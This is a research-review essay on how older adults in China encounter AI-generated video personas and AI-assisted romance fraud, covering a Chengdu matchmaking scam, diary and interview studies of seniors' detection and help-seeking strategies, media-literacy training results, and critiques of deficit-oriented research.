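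The magazine found that most AI-boss videos carried a notice, in small type in the bottom left corner, that AI had generated the content. One relative said the family hadn't stopped their grandmother from watching short videos because she had few other pleasures. She lived in the countryside, the young people were rarely with her, and she couldn't read, so a written label of any size would be no use to her. An audible warning might help, though the magazine doesn't report that any platform offers one.

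The reporters also watched a livestream in which an elderly woman made dumplings while chatting to an AI boss. The voice was that of a middle-aged man with a regional accent and sounded nothing like the one in the account's videos, but who he was no longer seemed to matter. She may have believed in him or wanted company, as the viewers of AI grandchildren did.

A police case from Chengdu shows how the same approach can become fraud on a larger scale. *67岁“李哥”年入600万元，50多位45岁以上单身女性被骗* (刘, 2026) reports that police arrested 28 suspects at a supposed matchmaking business that began operating in October 2025. The business took over 1 million yuan from more than 50 single women aged 45 and over, or very roughly 20,000 yuan from each.

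According to the police, the group worked in stages. Livestream hosts invited "sisters" aged 50 to 70 who were looking for a partner, while colleagues used voice changers to call in as eligible men. Editors used AI to produce videos and life stories of successful older men. A "matchmaker" then moved the conversation to WeChat and sent profiles, such as one for "Brother Li", a 67-year-old with an income of 6 million yuan and homes in Hangzhou and Shanghai. After a woman paid, an employee chatted with her from a fake account for a while, then broke off contact, blaming incompatible personalities.

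The pictures of the men were all AI-generated, and the group showed the same face to one woman as Mr Li and to another as Mr Wang. Each woman saw only her own suitor, so she couldn't notice that the face was reused. An officer uncovered the business when he visited its office after one woman asked for her 2,000 yuan back. He found desks for sales staff, video editors and livestream hosts, but no matchmakers.

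The generated face was only one part of this fraud, and people carried out the other parts. A woman who couldn't tell that the photograph was fake could still have stopped at other points, such as when a stranger asked for money before she had spoken to the man. Advice to be wary of advance fees would therefore have protected her even if the photograph had been a perfect fake.

### Strategies that older viewers already use

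Tang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding strategies employed by seniors in identifying deepfakes*, found that older people judged videos using the person's appearance, other things in the picture, the sound, their own knowledge and outside sources.

Huang, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Through the eyes of seniors*, followed 30 people aged 55 and over for three weeks by having them keep diaries. Their strategies fell into four categories:

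- source, such as who posted the video
- endorsement, such as whether other people or organisations support it
- media, such as the quality of the picture and sound
- content, such as whether the story makes sense

Participants often combined two kinds of evidence from outside the picture, source and endorsement, with either media or content, for example. Most comments on r/RealOrAI, in contrast, named a detail in the item itself.

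The number of combinations increased over the three weeks. *Can Seniors Spot Deepfakes?*, an earlier diary report from the same team (Chun, Huang and colleagues), found that older people identified deepfakes well and became more accurate as they learned to combine strategies. This is encouraging, but keeping a diary about deepfakes is itself practice. Without a group that kept no diary, it is hard to say whether the participants would have improved anyway, or whether they continued after the researchers stopped asking.

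### Help from other people

Many older people also ask others whether a claim is true. For *When Trust Facilitates Risk*, Duan and He (2026) interviewed 35 Beijing residents aged 50 and over about false information and online fraud. Some asked a child or grandchild to look up a claim. Others asked friends in a WeChat group for square dancing, and if the group was unsure, someone might suggest contacting a community worker or the local police officer.

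Institutions helped too. One man got a call from someone claiming to be a police officer, but his phone showed that 53 users had reported the number as fraudulent. Another participant had installed an app that supposedly checked for traffic offences and had sent his licence details to a stranger. He became suspicious and scanned the app with the government's National Anti-Fraud Center app, which identified it as a scam. These tools worked because other people had already reported the caller or the software, whereas a newly generated video has no such record.

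The same relationships could also spread false information. About 30 of the participants considered information more reliable when it came from people they knew. One woman bought a herbal product that a relative had recommended, even though she recognised that the claims about it were misleading. She wanted to make the relative happy and thought she might need the relative's help one day. Correcting the relative would have caused embarrassment, and the product's price was small by comparison.

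Duan and He call this the "human sentiment barrier". Because of it, a person can judge a video correctly and still forward it, praise it or buy what it advertises. It also keeps victims quiet. One participant lost 20,000 yuan in an investment recommended by a close friend and was too ashamed to ever tell her family. If women who paid a fictional suitor feel the same, many of them will not go to the police.

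Of the 35 participants, 23 had suffered a financial or social loss through deceptive content. The researchers looked partly for people with extensive experience of false information, so this proportion isn't an estimate for older people in Beijing. The examples also include text messages, phone calls and QR codes offering free eggs, so the study is better evidence about how people seek help than about fabricated video.

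### What training has achieved

In the best-known controlled study, published in 2022, Moore and Hancock tested a digital media literacy course for older adults. Among the 143 people who took it, accuracy in telling true news headlines from false ones rose from 64% to 85%. In a comparison group of 238 people who didn't, it rose only from 55% to 57%.

That is a large improvement, though the two groups started nine points apart and so probably differed in other ways. The course taught people to investigate a claim and the test gave them one they could investigate, but viewers in a feed would have to stop scrolling before they could do the same.

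Training people to spot visual flaws has helped less. In the 2022 study of edited photographs, a short instructional video improved performance only marginally. More recent experiments with generated faces are more promising. Washburn and colleagues cite one in which brief instruction helped people tell generated faces from real ones, and another in which longer training had lasting effects, but they note that researchers still need to extend this work to older people.

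None of these experiments tested whether training helps older people with fabricated video in a feed. A good test would count the real clips people wrongly reject as well as the fakes they catch. It should also measure whether participants who know a presenter is artificial still ask who is selling something, because the people who bought from AI grandchildren would have passed a test of detection alone.

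### Whether this research treats older people as incapable

Critics say that much of this work assumes older people lack something. Duan and He describe a growing challenge to such "deficit-oriented" research and cite work by Quan-Haase and colleagues, who found wide differences in older people's skills, motives and habits online. Yet Duan and He make a similar assumption in their own introduction, where they write that older adults "lack the necessary cognitive and digital literacy" to deal with complex online environments. They go on to describe older people who deal with these environments in several sensible ways.

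The criticism is partly right. Four of the five studies in the table had no younger group, so they can't show that a weakness is specific to older people. They also define "older" very differently from one another.

| Study | Youngest age included | Older participants | Younger group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washburn and colleagues | 60 | 86 | Yes |
| Zhang | 60 | 101, plus 18 in the experiment | No |
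| Huang and colleagues | 55 | 30 | No |
| Song and colleagues | 52 | 16 | No |
| Duan and He | 50 | 35 | No |

A category that starts at 50 can include both a 52-year-old with a job and an 89-year-old widow, who may have little else in common. Duan and He start at 50 because many Chinese women retire between 50 and 55 and then have time and savings that attract fraudsters. On this reasoning, retirement and money, rather than cognitive problems, are part of the explanation for why older people are targeted.

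Researchers should still look for age differences, even if the results might be unflattering. The difference in the experiment with generated faces was large and specific, and older people could benefit from knowing that a pleasant, familiar-looking face is poor evidence that someone exists. Producers of AI bosses already design their videos for women in a particular age group, and protective measures that ignore age would fail to use the same knowledge.

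How people talk about the problem may also affect whether victims ask for help. Some of the viewers Song and colleagues interviewed no longer dared to show their faces online because strangers mocked older people for posting. A 69-year-old scam victim in Beijing was at first too embarrassed to tell friends, but spoke about it at a community event where everyone was describing their experiences. The others' accounts taught this participant what to watch for.
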